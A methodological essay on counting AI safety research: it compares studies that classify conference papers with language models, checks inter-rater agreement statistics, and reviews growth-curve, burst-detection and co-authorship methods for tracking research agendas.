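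The classification had two stages. In the first, the model was told to keep a paper as safety or ethics whenever it was unsure, because a later step could remove papers included by mistake but could not recover ones left out. It kept 8,374 papers, 3,172 of them as safety. In the second stage, a related DeepSeek model read these papers again with much longer instructions and scored how central the safety or ethics concern was. A score of 1 meant a side note, 2 a goal as important as any other, and 3 the main goal. Silva and Oduro removed the papers that scored 1, which left 2,182 confirmed safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Using the long instructions only on papers kept in the first stage cut the cost by about 81%.

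To check the first stage, they had Gemma, a language model from a different family, label 400 of the papers again. With the sample weighted to match the corpus, the two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper. One author then read the 30 papers on which the models disagreed. DeepSeek had kept 18 that the author would have dropped, and had dropped none that the author would have kept. This fits the instruction to keep doubtful papers. But only 200 of the 400 papers came from the 60,916 that DeepSeek had rejected, and nobody reviewed those that both models rejected, so the check could have missed several hundred relevant papers that DeepSeek had wrongly rejected.

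In a similar exercise, the forum post *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 at three machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. It classed 6.1% of the 2025 papers as safety, close to Silva and Oduro's 6.4%, so the method seems to give stable results when different people use it. The agreement is weaker evidence that the results are correct, because the post used another DeepSeek model and nearly the same four classes, so the two studies could share the same mistakes.

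### Why 85% agreement can be weak

Silva and Oduro also had Gemma repeat the second stage on 454 papers. It agreed with DeepSeek about 85% of the time on whether to confirm a paper. That sounds high, but two labellers who accept almost everything will often agree even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of papers on which the labellers agreed, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each accepts a paper. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Kappa for the confirmation step was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.61.

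The table below reconstructs, for 1,000 papers, how the two models must have voted to produce these figures.

| | Gemma confirms | Gemma removes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek confirms | 765 | 5 | 770 |
| DeepSeek removes | 145 | 85 | 230 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

The models agree on 765 + 85 = 850 papers, so Pₒ is 0.85. By chance, both would confirm 0.77 × 0.91 = 70% of papers and both would remove 0.23 × 0.09 = 2%, so Pₑ is 0.72. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72), or 0.46 before rounding.

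Kappa is low partly because, as Silva and Oduro explain, 77% of papers pass this step, which makes chance agreement common. It is also low because Gemma was more lenient and confirmed about 91%. If both models had confirmed 77%, kappa would have been 0.58.

They also report Gwet's AC1, which is less distorted when one answer dominates. It replaces Pₑ with 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two acceptance rates. Here p is 0.84 and AC1 is 0.79, which seems much more reassuring than kappa. But this step is meant to remove papers, and Gemma removed only 85 of the 230 that DeepSeek removed. Kappa reflects this disagreement better. The total of safety and ethics papers would have been about 18% higher if Gemma had done the confirming.

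One of the authors read 34 of the papers on which the models disagreed at this step and agreed with DeepSeek on 29, which supports the lower total. But this was one person's judgment, and an author could be expected to read the definitions as the study intended. A second reader from outside the project would have strengthened the check.

Published kappas also need checking. Roytburg and Miller tested their language-model filter on 120 papers and report a kappa of 0.925 between their two human annotators, who agreed on 111 of the papers. But 111 ÷ 120 is 0.925, so the figure appears to be the raw agreement rate. If each annotator accepted half the papers, the true kappa would be 0.85, and if each accepted 80%, it would be 0.77. Both would still be good results and higher than Silva and Oduro's 0.46, but the gap would be smaller than the one between the published figures.

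### The same papers under two sets of labels

Two labellers can apply a definition in the same way, and so get a high kappa, even if other people would choose a different definition. Silva and Oduro therefore compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's. They matched 4,317 papers by title, venue and year, which is 79% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had accepted from venues in both studies. Each row of the table shows how Silva and Oduro's first stage classified the papers that had one of Roytburg and Miller's labels.

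| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability and explanation | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The studies largely agree on which papers count as ethics but disagree about most of the safety papers. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classify as safety, Silva and Oduro classify only about 514 the same way.

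Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Roytburg and Miller defined AI safety for their model as making advanced systems robust, reliable and likely to behave as intended. Silva and Oduro put work on robustness and uncertainty in narrow models, along with most work on explanation, in the reliability class so that general improvements in reliability would not count as safety. About 583 of the 1,882 papers fell into that class. Readers who prefer the broader definition can combine the safety and reliability classes, which raises the match from 27% to 58%.

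About 604 papers then remain in general machine learning. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. In conservative reinforcement learning, for example, "conservative" means estimating cautiously the value of actions that the training data do not cover. This explanation is incomplete, because Roytburg and Miller's language model had classified safety as the papers' main topic based on the same abstracts. Either that model gave too much weight to the vocabulary or Silva and Oduro's was too strict. Someone would have to read a sample of the 604 to find out.

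The comparison starts from Roytburg and Miller's papers, so we can learn little from it about what they missed. Only about 680 of the 3,172 papers in Silva and Oduro's first-stage safety class are among the matched papers. This is partly because Roytburg and Miller collected their data before the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference, were available. Their keyword filter may also have rejected some of the missing papers.

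Because the two groups of safety papers overlap so little, results about one may not hold for the other. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers rarely write together, but the safety researchers they studied mostly work on robustness and explanation. Finding out whether the same is true of researchers concerned with catastrophe would require repeating the analysis on the narrower set of papers.

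### Why ETO's total is so much larger

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or roughly 2% of all AI research. That is more than 20 times Silva and Oduro's count of 2,182, although both cover six years.

ETO finds more safety articles mainly because its collection is larger. It ran its classifier on the English-language AI articles in a database of more than 280 million scholarly works, which includes journals and preprints as well as conferences. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the AI articles, there must be more than two million of them, compared with Silva and Oduro's 69,290. The larger collection also explains why ETO finds a smaller share of safety work despite its broader definition. A typical AI article applies existing methods to a problem in another area, and such articles are less common at the leading conferences.

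ETO defines safety research as work that aims to ensure that AI systems in real use do what people intend, with few harmful side effects. The definition includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, testing and user training. ETO calls it "broad by design" and warns readers with a narrower idea of the field that its figures may describe a different body of work. Classifier errors affect the total less than the choice of definition does. If the precision and recall from ETO's tests held for the whole collection, the corrected total would be 45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 41,000.

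The definition is broad, but it ordinarily excludes research agendas, so a strict reader would leave out "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which is also missing from Toner and Acharya's clusters. Articles whose main contribution is abstract are also less likely to qualify. This counts against agent foundations, which Silva and Oduro's narrower definition includes as a topic.

ETO's totals from different editions do not form a reliable series. *The state of global AI safety research* counts about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, 40% of them (about 12,000) with American authors. ETO's later figures for 2018 to 2023 are 45,000 articles and 30%, or about 13,500 American articles. Its newest table, for 2019 to 2024, lists 11,829 American articles, or 21% of a total that must be around 56,000. The American count fell in this table even though replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised it, since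 the same table shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. The underlying data probably changed, perhaps in how ETO identifies authors' institutions. Growth is therefore better measured across the years within a single edition.

### Hand curation

The annual *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* relies on people to read and sort the literature. According to its *Methodology*, the 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025 and includes only technical work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks). It leaves out policy, misuse and strategy.

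The team gathered more than 3,000 links. They took preprints that mention "AI safety", "AI alignment" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. They added every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field, and every AI post on LessWrong, the larger site connected with it. A language model removed the clearly irrelevant links and suggested an agenda for each of the others. Because the model made systematic omissions, the team then reclassified the remaining links by hand. The review includes about 800 links under roughly 70 agendas. The team asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

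The review is the only one of these sources that uses the research agenda as its unit. It groups work by shared methods or aims, or by the leaders and collaborators involved, and a paper can belong to several agendas. Its entries also include information that no bibliographic database has. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), for example, explains how the work is supposed to reduce risk and names some of the people involved. The team lists agendas it knows to be inactive in a section called the "Graveyard", which analysts can use to find agendas that may have faded.

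Hand curation is a poor basis for measuring growth. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The team attributes the increase to both a more thorough search and growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20% a year. At that rate, the 300 links from 2024 would have become 360, so most of the increase to 800 probably came from the more thorough search. The team also reorganizes its categories each year, so an agenda can disappear from the list because the curators merged it with another.

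The table sets the six counts side by side.

| Study | Collection | How it chose papers | Safety works accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | CSET's citation map, before its August 2021 update | Keywords to find clusters, then reading | 15,197, of which about 84% relevant |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Trained classifier | About 45,000 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 papers from twelve venues, 2020–2025 | Keywords, then a language model | 2,874, plus 609 that mix safety and ethics |
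| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers from ten venues, 2020–2025 | Language model with definitions, in two stages | 2,182 |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 55,794 papers from three venues, 2019–2026 | Language model with definitions | 2,328 |
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | More than 3,000 links, mostly from one year | Language-model filter, then reading | About 800 |

### Work that never reaches a conference

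Even a perfect rule for deciding which papers belong to the field will miss those that aren't in the collection. Much AI safety work appears in forum posts, workshop papers, preprints and company reports, and some is never shared outside the organization that produced it.

Counts of research on dangerous capabilities show how much these decisions can matter. Such research tests whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon or copy itself to another computer. Silva and Oduro found 11 papers from a six-year period that were mainly about evaluating dangerous capabilities. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* (2025) lists, for a single year, 6 papers on weapons of mass destruction, 3 on self-replication and 13 on whether models can carry out long tasks on their own. These add up to 22, twice Silva and Oduro's six-year total, even without the 34 other papers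 listed under the general heading of capability evaluations.

Work that stays outside conferences explains only part of this difference. Researchers often present evaluations as benchmarks, and Silva and Oduro excluded the tracks for datasets and benchmarks. Their model assigned each paper only one main topic, so a paper that tested for dangerous abilities by attacking a model could have gone under red-teaming, which has 422 papers. Some preprints in the Shallow Review may also reach a conference in a later year.

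The boundaries between topics may also matter. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluation from three conferences that Silva and Oduro also covered, five times as many as they found. Part of the gap arises because its count includes 2026, the year with by far the most safety papers. The rest must come from how the two studies' models sorted papers among topics. Counts for small topics are therefore much less reliable than the total for the field, which is nearly the same in both studies.

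Other agendas are almost as hard to see. Silva and Oduro found 2 papers on AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its users), 3 on model organisms (models that researchers give a harmful trait to study it) and 14 on scheming and deception. The Shallow Review lists 13 papers on deception, 7 on scheming and 9 on sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, though some papers may appear under more than one heading. Agent foundations has 37 papers in Silva and Oduro's corpus, which is few for an agenda more than ten years old.

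Silva and Oduro found 28 papers on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, and conclude that the catastrophic risks cited in the public case for the field are almost absent from its peer-reviewed output. This fairly describes the main tracks of these ten conferences, given how Silva and Oduro labelled the papers. Their data don't support the same conclusion about the whole field, because their collection leaves out the places where such work most often appears. The four topics also don't cover all research on catastrophe, since some people study interpretability or oversight out of concern about the same risks.

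A count that omits some venues can make an agenda appear to emerge or decline when the amount of research hasn't changed. Suppose the researchers on an agenda produce 40 pieces of work every year. In the first year they post 38 on forums and publish 2 at conferences, and five years later they publish 20 at conferences. A conference count would rise tenfold. If a company then hired the researchers and kept their results private, the count would fall to zero while the research went on. Author records can help expose this false decline, because they would still list the same people as employees of the company.

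Adding preprints would close part of the gap. Roytburg and Miller excluded them because they have not passed peer review and because the same paper often appears later at a conference and would be counted twice. ETO addresses double counting by treating two records as one article if, for instance, they share a title and either a publication year or a list of references. The lack of peer review is a reason to exclude preprints from a study of what the mainstream accepts, but a preprint is good evidence that an agenda is still active, even if every reviewer would reject it.

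Forum posts are harder to include, because a post can be anything from a full experiment to a passing thought. It would be safer to count them separately and compare the yearly totals for posts and papers. If posts fall while papers rise, the work has probably moved to conferences, and if both fall, the agenda is more likely to be fading. Neither count would include private research, which ETO's database also excludes. The *Shallow Review* likewise uses only public information.

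### Counting under a narrow and a broad definition

Reasonable people disagree about what counts as AI safety, so it helps to repeat any count under a narrow and a broad definition, using the same collection and the same years. The results below are invented to show how this works.

| | Year 1 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All papers in the collection | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Narrow definition | 50 (1%) | 300 (3%) |
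| Broad definition | 500 (10%) | 1,100 (11%) |
| Broad definition only | 450 (9%) | 800 (8%) |

The field seems to be emerging rapidly under the narrow definition, since its share has tripled. The narrow count reached 300 papers, 200 more than it would have at a constant share. The broad count is only 100 papers above the 1,000 it would have reached at a constant share. Up to half of the narrow count's extra growth could therefore come from work that once counted only under the broad definition. Researchers may have begun to describe the same work in terms of catastrophic risk, or they may have switched from image classifiers to language models. Reading papers by the same authors from both years would show which happened.

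Absorption would produce the opposite pattern if researchers kept the methods but dropped the original framing. The narrow count would fall while the broad one rose. If both counts fall, fading is more plausible, provided the collection still covers the venues where the researchers publish.

For this comparison to work, the broad definition has to include everything the narrow one does. Silva and Oduro's classes make that easy, since one can add reliability to safety. ETO's labels could also supply a broad count. ETO's *Documentation* for its OpenAlex overlay explains that labels from the same classifier are available for works in OpenAlex, a large open database. Because ETO's definition leaves out some work that a narrower one could accept, anyone who uses its labels for the broad count should first add every paper the narrow definition accepted.

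## Counting papers over time

Once an analyst has fixed a corpus and a definition of an agenda, they can count the agenda's papers in each year. The raw count measures how much work is going on, so it is the figure to check when someone claims an agenda has died. The agenda's share is its count divided by the number of papers in a stated larger set from the same period. Changes in share show whether the agenda is growing faster or slower than other research in that set. The growth rate is the change over a period divided by the value at its start, and it allows comparisons between agendas of very different sizes. The three measures can move in different directions, as they did for AI safety in 2025.

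### How fast safety papers multiplied

The table gives Silva and Oduro's series. Subtracting the yearly counts they published from their six-year total leaves 126 safety papers for 2021 and 2022 combined.

| Year | All accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
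| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

A convenient way to express growth is the time a quantity takes to double:

Doubling time = years elapsed × ln 2 ÷ ln(final value ÷ starting value)

The count of safety papers had a doubling time of 5 × 0.693 ÷ ln(1,282 ÷ 34), or 0.95 years (about 11.5 months). Their share of conference papers rose thirteenfold, doubling every 16 months. The count grew faster than the share because the conferences also doubled in size about every 39 months. The logarithm of the count's growth (3.63) is the sum of the logarithms for the share (2.56) and the conferences (1.07), so on a logarithmic scale the conferences' expansion accounts for 29% of the rise in safety papers.

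Counts can be misleading without this correction. For example, the number of AI ethics papers rose nearly fourfold, from 318 to 1,213, but their share only rose from 4.6% to 6.0%.

A doubling time is an average, and growth was uneven. The safety share doubled every 22 months from 2020 to 2023 and every 11 to 12 months from 2023 to 2025. Whether growth was slowing by 2025 depends on the measure. The number of safety papers at the conferences rose by 420 in 2024 and by 702 in 2025, but its annual growth rate fell from 263% to 121%. The safety share rose by about 2.5 percentage points in each of those years.

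### The small starting number

All these figures depend on the count of 34 papers for 2020. Even in a complete collection, the number of safety papers reviewers accept in a year depends partly on chance. A 95% interval that allows for this is about 24 to 48 papers, which gives a doubling time of 10 to 13 months for the count and 14 to 19 months for the share.

Labelling errors could matter more. Silva and Oduro report that the share after their lenient first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the confirmed share in every year. They take this steady gap as evidence that the leniency did not create the trend. But the same gap in percentage points is a much larger proportion of a small share. Adding 1.5 points to the starting share of 0.5% and the final share of 6.4% gives 2.0% and 7.9%, a fourfold rise with a doubling time of about 30 months.

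On these figures, the second stage removed about three-quarters of the candidates from 2020 but only a fifth of those from 2025. The confirmed series is probably the better measure of work that is centrally about safety, since a small, constant number of wrongly kept papers would hide growth. But it is sensitive to errors in the second stage. If that stage wrongly removed 34 of the roughly 100 papers it discarded from 2020, the true starting number was 68 and the share doubled every 22 months. Safety research grew quickly in both series, but the thirteenfold figure depends on the step where the two language models agreed least.

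Other collections show slower growth. ETO, which defines safety research much more broadly, found that it grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, doubling about every 29 months. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) searched the Scopus database from 1995 to June 2025 and found that 81.58% of the publications came from the last five years. A literature that doubles steadily every 25 months would have the same proportion of recent work, so this figure does not imply a sudden surge.

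### Shares inside a growing field

Silva and Oduro also divided each year's safety papers by topic. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and they write that it "almost disappeared". Interpretability, which they group with a small amount of work on monitoring, fell from 55.9% to 32.5%. The trends look different when measured by number of papers instead of percentages.

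| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations: papers | 6 | about 8 |
| Agent foundations: share of safety papers | 17.6% | 0.6% |
| Agent foundations: share of all accepted papers | 0.09% | 0.04% |
| Interpretability: papers | 19 | about 417 |
| Interpretability: share of safety papers | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Interpretability: share of all accepted papers | 0.27% | 2.1% |

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold, so any topic that grew more slowly lost share. Interpretability was one of the fastest-growing topics in the collection. It grew 22-fold, and its share of all machine-learning and language research rose more than sevenfold, even though its share of safety papers fell. A falling share of safety papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are abandoning a topic.

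Agent foundations researchers published about the same number of papers at these conferences each year while newcomers went to work on language models. Of the 37 agent foundations papers, 6 appeared in 2020 and 8 in 2025, which leaves 23 for the four years between, or about six a year. Counts this small can't establish a trend in either direction. The 2020 percentage is also uncertain, since six papers out of 34 gives a 95% interval from 8% to 34%. Silva and Oduro mark the shares as unstable in any year with fewer than 50 safety papers.

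An agenda's share of safety papers measures how much of the safety community's attention it receives, while its share of all accepted papers is more useful for judging whether it is spreading through the mainstream. A drop in either share shows that the agenda is fading only if the number of papers on it also falls.

### Where the papers appear

Machine-learning and language-processing conferences published 97.1% of the safety papers, close to the share expected by chance, since they published 97.5% of all papers in the collection.

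An analyst can correct for the size of a group of venues by dividing a topic's share of papers there by the group's share of the whole collection. A result of 1 means the topic is as common at those venues as in the collection overall. For safety papers at the mainstream conferences, the result is 0.971 ÷ 0.975, or just under 1. At the three ethics conferences, which published 63 safety papers, it is about 1.2. For ethics papers at those same three conferences, it is 14. Safety therefore had no specialist venue in this collection, which excludes workshops.

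The set of conferences in a count can also change from year to year. NAACL, a language-processing conference, did not meet in 2020 or 2023 but accepted 561 papers in 2024. A topic popular at NAACL would appear to jump in 2024 even if interest in it had not changed. Repeating the count with only the conferences that met every year would show whether the jump came from the change in conferences.

### Fitting a growth curve

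Counts and shares describe the past. Several methods go further and try to identify an agenda's stage of growth, which would help a funder decide whether it is early or late. The oldest fits an S-shaped logistic curve, which rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off:

y(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−(t − a)/b))

Here K is the ceiling, b sets how gradual the rise is, and a is the time of fastest growth, when y reaches half the ceiling. *Strategic forecasting of internet of things technologies through patent social network* (2023) fits this curve to cumulative patent counts. It warns that the ceiling is uncertain and unstable for young technologies, and that the curve assumes a single wave of growth.

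The last three shares in Silva and Oduro's series show how serious the problem is. Three equally spaced values are enough to determine a logistic curve. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are 1 divided by the shares for 2023, 2024 and 2025, then:

K = (z₁ + z₃ − 2z₂) ÷ (z₁z₃ − z₂²)

This gives a ceiling of 7.6% of accepted papers, which suggests that safety's expansion is nearly over. A 2025 count 10% higher would raise the ceiling to 9.4%, and one 20% higher would raise it to 11.9%. The original curve passes exactly through the three points used to calculate it, but an analyst who relied on that fit would miss that the curve implies only one safety paper in 2020, when there were 34.

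An analyst fitting a logistic curve to paper counts must first choose between the cumulative total and the number per year. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, lists this choice as the first difficulty with logistic curves. A cumulative total can never fall, so when an agenda loses all its authors, its total only levels off. The survey also describes 35,000 fits to simulated data with random noise, which researchers used to build tables of the uncertainty in each parameter. These tables help if a topic follows a logistic curve, but they do not test whether research topics do. Fitted curves also tend to flatten too early and too low, and the survey recommends choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Without that correction, an analyst would tend to conclude that young agendas are mature.

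Cumulative paper counts follow a logistic curve only approximately. If they followed it exactly, yearly output would rise and fall symmetrically, but *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) notes that publication rates usually fall somewhat faster than they rose.

### Burst detection

Burst detection looks for periods when a topic is unusually common, without assuming any overall shape. Kleinberg (2002), in *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams*, devised the standard algorithm, originally to organize his own e-mail. He imagined a source that switches between states, each producing messages at a different rate, and looked for the sequence of states that best explains when the messages arrived. A simple two-state version suits conferences, whose papers arrive in yearly batches:

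1. Calculate p₀, the topic's share over the whole period. This is the normal state.
2. Set the share in the burst state to p₁ = s × p₀, where the analyst chooses s.
3. For a year with r papers on the topic out of d, the cost of a state with share p is −r ln p − (d − r) ln(1 − p), plus a constant. The cost is low if the state makes that year's count likely.
4. Add a charge of γ ln n for each switch into the burst state, where n is the number of years. Switching back is free.
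5. Choose the sequence of states with the lowest total cost.

The charge in step 4 stops the algorithm from treating every small fluctuation as a burst. The analyst usually sets γ to 1.

Published studies use different values of s, which some software calls density scaling. *A large-scale bibliometric analysis of global climate change research* (2021) uses 1.2, and *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (2020) uses 2. In Silva and Oduro's series, where p₀ is 3.1%, these two values give different starting dates for the rise of AI safety, and a value of 4 gives no burst.

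| Value of s | Share at which the burst state fits better | First burst year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.5% | 2024 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 2025 |
| 4 | 6.9% | None |

The burst's start date also depends on when the analyst stops collecting data. With s = 2 and data only to 2024, the burst would have begun in 2024. Adding 2025 raises the normal share, so 2024 no longer qualifies. A burst date is therefore a poor estimate of when a still-growing agenda began, and studies that report one should repeat the analysis with other settings.

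Minimum keyword counts may keep small agendas out of the analysis. *Measuring scientific buzz* (2018) applied Kleinberg's algorithm to 74,232 AI papers but considered only the 2,770 keywords that appeared in at least 20 of them. In Silva and Oduro's collection, the same threshold would exclude AI control, model organisms and scheming.

Researchers have checked burst detection mainly by judging whether its results look right. In *Mapping Topics and Topic Bursts in PNAS*, Mane and Börner mapped papers published from 1982 to 2001 in PNAS, a leading general science journal, and had six experts comment on the maps. *TrendNets* (2019) compares the burst-detection algorithm with other detectors on synthetic data. These are reasonable checks of whether a burst occurred, but neither tests whether a topic that bursts will keep growing.

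### Sorting topics by stage of life

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, sorted AI topics into four stages: emerging, booming, mature and declining. They collected 104,482 papers from 22 conferences for 2020 to 2025 and converted each title and abstract into numbers that represent its meaning. Software grouped similar papers into 324 topics. Each topic's place on a chart with four quadrants depends on its annual growth from 2023 to 2025 and the average publication year of its papers:

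Annual growth = √(papers in 2025 ÷ papers in 2023) − 1

Safety and robustness topics had the steepest growth in papers and citations, while machine translation and work on graph-based networks were flat or declining.

The two axes are not fully independent, because both come from the same yearly counts. Fast growth makes a topic look new: a topic with equal output every year from 2020 to 2025 has an average year of 2022.5, whereas one whose output doubles every year over the same period has an average of about 2024.1.

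A more serious problem is that the 2025 data are incomplete. Xue and colleagues' collection has 20,944 papers for 2023 but only 18,145 for 2025, although Silva and Oduro's ten conferences nearly doubled in size over those years. A topic with a constant share of the collection would appear to shrink by 7% a year, or by 20% a year in computer vision, where the total drops from 4,509 to 2,871. Missing proceedings alone could put some topics in the declining quadrant. Using each topic's share of papers within each group of conferences would largely correct this.

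Xue and colleagues had doctoral students rate their system for retrieving and summarizing papers, but they did not test whether topics in the emerging quadrant later boomed. The quadrants therefore describe topics, but their accuracy as a forecast is unknown. The method also required at least 50 papers to form a topic, and agent foundations has fewer than that in Silva and Oduro's collection.

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used shares instead. It calculated each topic's monthly share of 13,388 preprints that users of the Hugging Face website had recommended. Fixed rules then assigned the topic to a phase of the "hype cycle", a popular account in which a technology passes through excitement and disappointment before it matures. A topic well below its peak share with no sign of recovery goes into the "trough of disillusionment". The rules put large language models there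 even though the number of papers about them was still growing, so the label is a poor guide to whether researchers had lost interest.

Du and colleagues also report that the typical topic took eight months to reach its peak share and then lost half of it within one month. Chance could produce much of this pattern, because the study included topics with as few as 15 papers. A topic that averages two papers a month will occasionally have a month with five or six, and a return to two would look like a sharp decline.

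### An early-warning sign for sudden growth

Only one of these studies tested its method on later years. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, extracted keywords from 80,814 papers at five conferences from 2017 to 2025. They argue that major topics stay marginal for years and then surge across several conferences within one to three years, a pattern they call a topical phase transition. Papers with a keyword containing "language model" numbered fewer than 340 a year until 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. Reinforcement learning, their example of smooth growth, rose from 138 papers in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025. The conferences grew at almost exactly the same rate, so its share of papers hardly changed.

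Some of the suddenness may come from researchers renaming existing work, which makes an old topic look new in a keyword count. Khanbayov and Kurban note that the label "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021, before the broader label took over.

Their early-warning sign has four criteria, all of which a topic must meet:

- It first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
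- Its count grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
- It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers in the latest year.

They set the thresholds using data from 2017 to 2021 and applied them to 223 topics as of 2022. They then checked which topics "exploded", meaning that their yearly count reached at least three times its 2022 level in any year from 2023 to 2025.

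| | Exploded | Did not explode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 topics flagged, 19 exploded, a precision of 27%. Those 19 were among 30 topics that exploded in all, a recall of 63%. Since 13.5% of all the topics exploded, a flagged topic was about twice as likely to explode as a topic picked at random. The sign was 2.4 times as common among topics that exploded as among those that did not. It is useful for drawing up a list of topics to watch but far too weak to justify a grant by itself.

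The definition of an explosion also depends on the field's overall growth, although Khanbayov and Kurban say that a relative threshold avoids this. Their collection grew from 8,733 papers in 2022 to 19,800 in 2025, so a topic with a constant share would have more than doubled. To triple by 2025, a topic needed its share to rise by only about a third. Repeating the test with shares would show whether the sign can identify topics whose share rises substantially.

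The test was not completely independent of the later years either, because Khanbayov and Kurban chose the criteria after studying five known successes, including large language models and a graphics technique that first appears in their data in 2024. Their published ranking also lists "large language model" and "large language models" as separate topics. If the test did the same, it counted some events twice among its 30 explosions. They compared the sign only with the overall rate of explosions, so a simpler rule, such as picking the topics that grew fastest in 2022, might have done just as well.

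Interpretability was one of the agendas that failed. Its paper count rose 4.4-fold, but it did not meet the first criterion because it was already present before 2020. The sign will tend to miss older agendas that attract new interest. This is a serious weakness for AI safety, where several agendas were obscure for years before large language models made them practical to study.

The narrower label "mechanistic interpretability" does meet the criteria in the 2025 data, with 13 papers in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban suggest it could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Du and colleagues put the same topic on a stable plateau, their category for topics that fit none of the other phases. They measured shares of popular preprints, so the two studies could both be describing their own data correctly. The 2027 conferences will provide a real test if analysts compare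 the topic's growth with that of the conferences.

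## Following authors between research directions

According to Gavin, who co-wrote an early *Shallow Review*, the active agendas in AI alignment changed completely in five years. Topic counts can show such a change, but not whether the same researchers switched agendas or left and were replaced by others. An analyst can find out by following names through author lists, which works even if researchers have renamed their agenda.

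### Building a co-authorship network

A co-authorship network is a graph whose nodes are authors, with a link between any two who have written a paper in the corpus together and a record of how many papers they share. A paper with n authors creates n(n − 1) ÷ 2 links, which is 3 for three authors and 190 for twenty, so one company report with twenty authors can count for more than sixty papers with three authors each. A common correction gives each of a paper's links a weight of 1 ÷ (n − 1), so that every author gets a total weight of 1 from each paper, however many people wrote it.

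The analyst also has to decide how long a link lasts. If links never expire, the network can only grow, and an agenda that everyone has left will look as large as ever. Building a separate network for each three-year period avoids this.

Author names are another source of error. If the analyst treats two people with the same name as one, the merged author has an unusually long list of papers and seems to connect groups that have never met. If one person's papers appear under two names, one author seems to leave and another to arrive. Identifiers such as ORCID, which gives each researcher a unique number, settle many cases. For the rest, analysts compare institutions, e-mail addresses, subjects and frequent co-authors. A rule that joins two records only when they share a co-author will miss people who changed collaborators, and those are often the people who moved between agendas. Since false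 mergers produce highly connected authors, it makes sense to check the most connected authors by hand.

### Measuring overlap between two agendas

The usual measure of author overlap is the Jaccard index:

J = authors in both agendas ÷ authors in at least one of them

Suppose 80 people publish on one agenda, 120 on another, and 20 on both. The two agendas have 80 + 120 − 20 = 180 authors between them, so J, the share who publish on both, is 20 ÷ 180, or 11%. If five of the shared authors were each counted as two people because their names were recorded differently, J would come out at 8%. If instead five pairs of different people, one from each agenda, were each counted as one person, J would come out at 14%.

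Some overlap occurs by chance. If each agenda's authors were a random sample from a community of 2,000, the two agendas would share about 80 × 120 ÷ 2,000 = 4.8 people, so an overlap of 20 is roughly four times what chance would give. This comparison depends heavily on the choice of community. With a pool of 500 people, the expected overlap would be about 19, so chance alone could explain an overlap of 20.

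The Jaccard index is a poor way to detect a small agenda moving into a larger one. In the first section's invented example, agenda B appeared to have faded, but 70 of its 90 original authors might have been working under a new name. If 300 people publish under that name, the index is 70 ÷ 320, or 22%. Dividing by the 90 original authors instead gives 78%, which is much better evidence that the agenda continued.

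### Newcomers, retention and the largest group

The newcomer share is the fraction of an agenda's authors in a given year who have not published on it before. A high share could mean rapid growth or rapid turnover, so the analyst also needs the total number of authors each year. The share is too high in the first years of any corpus because authors who published before the records begin are counted as new.

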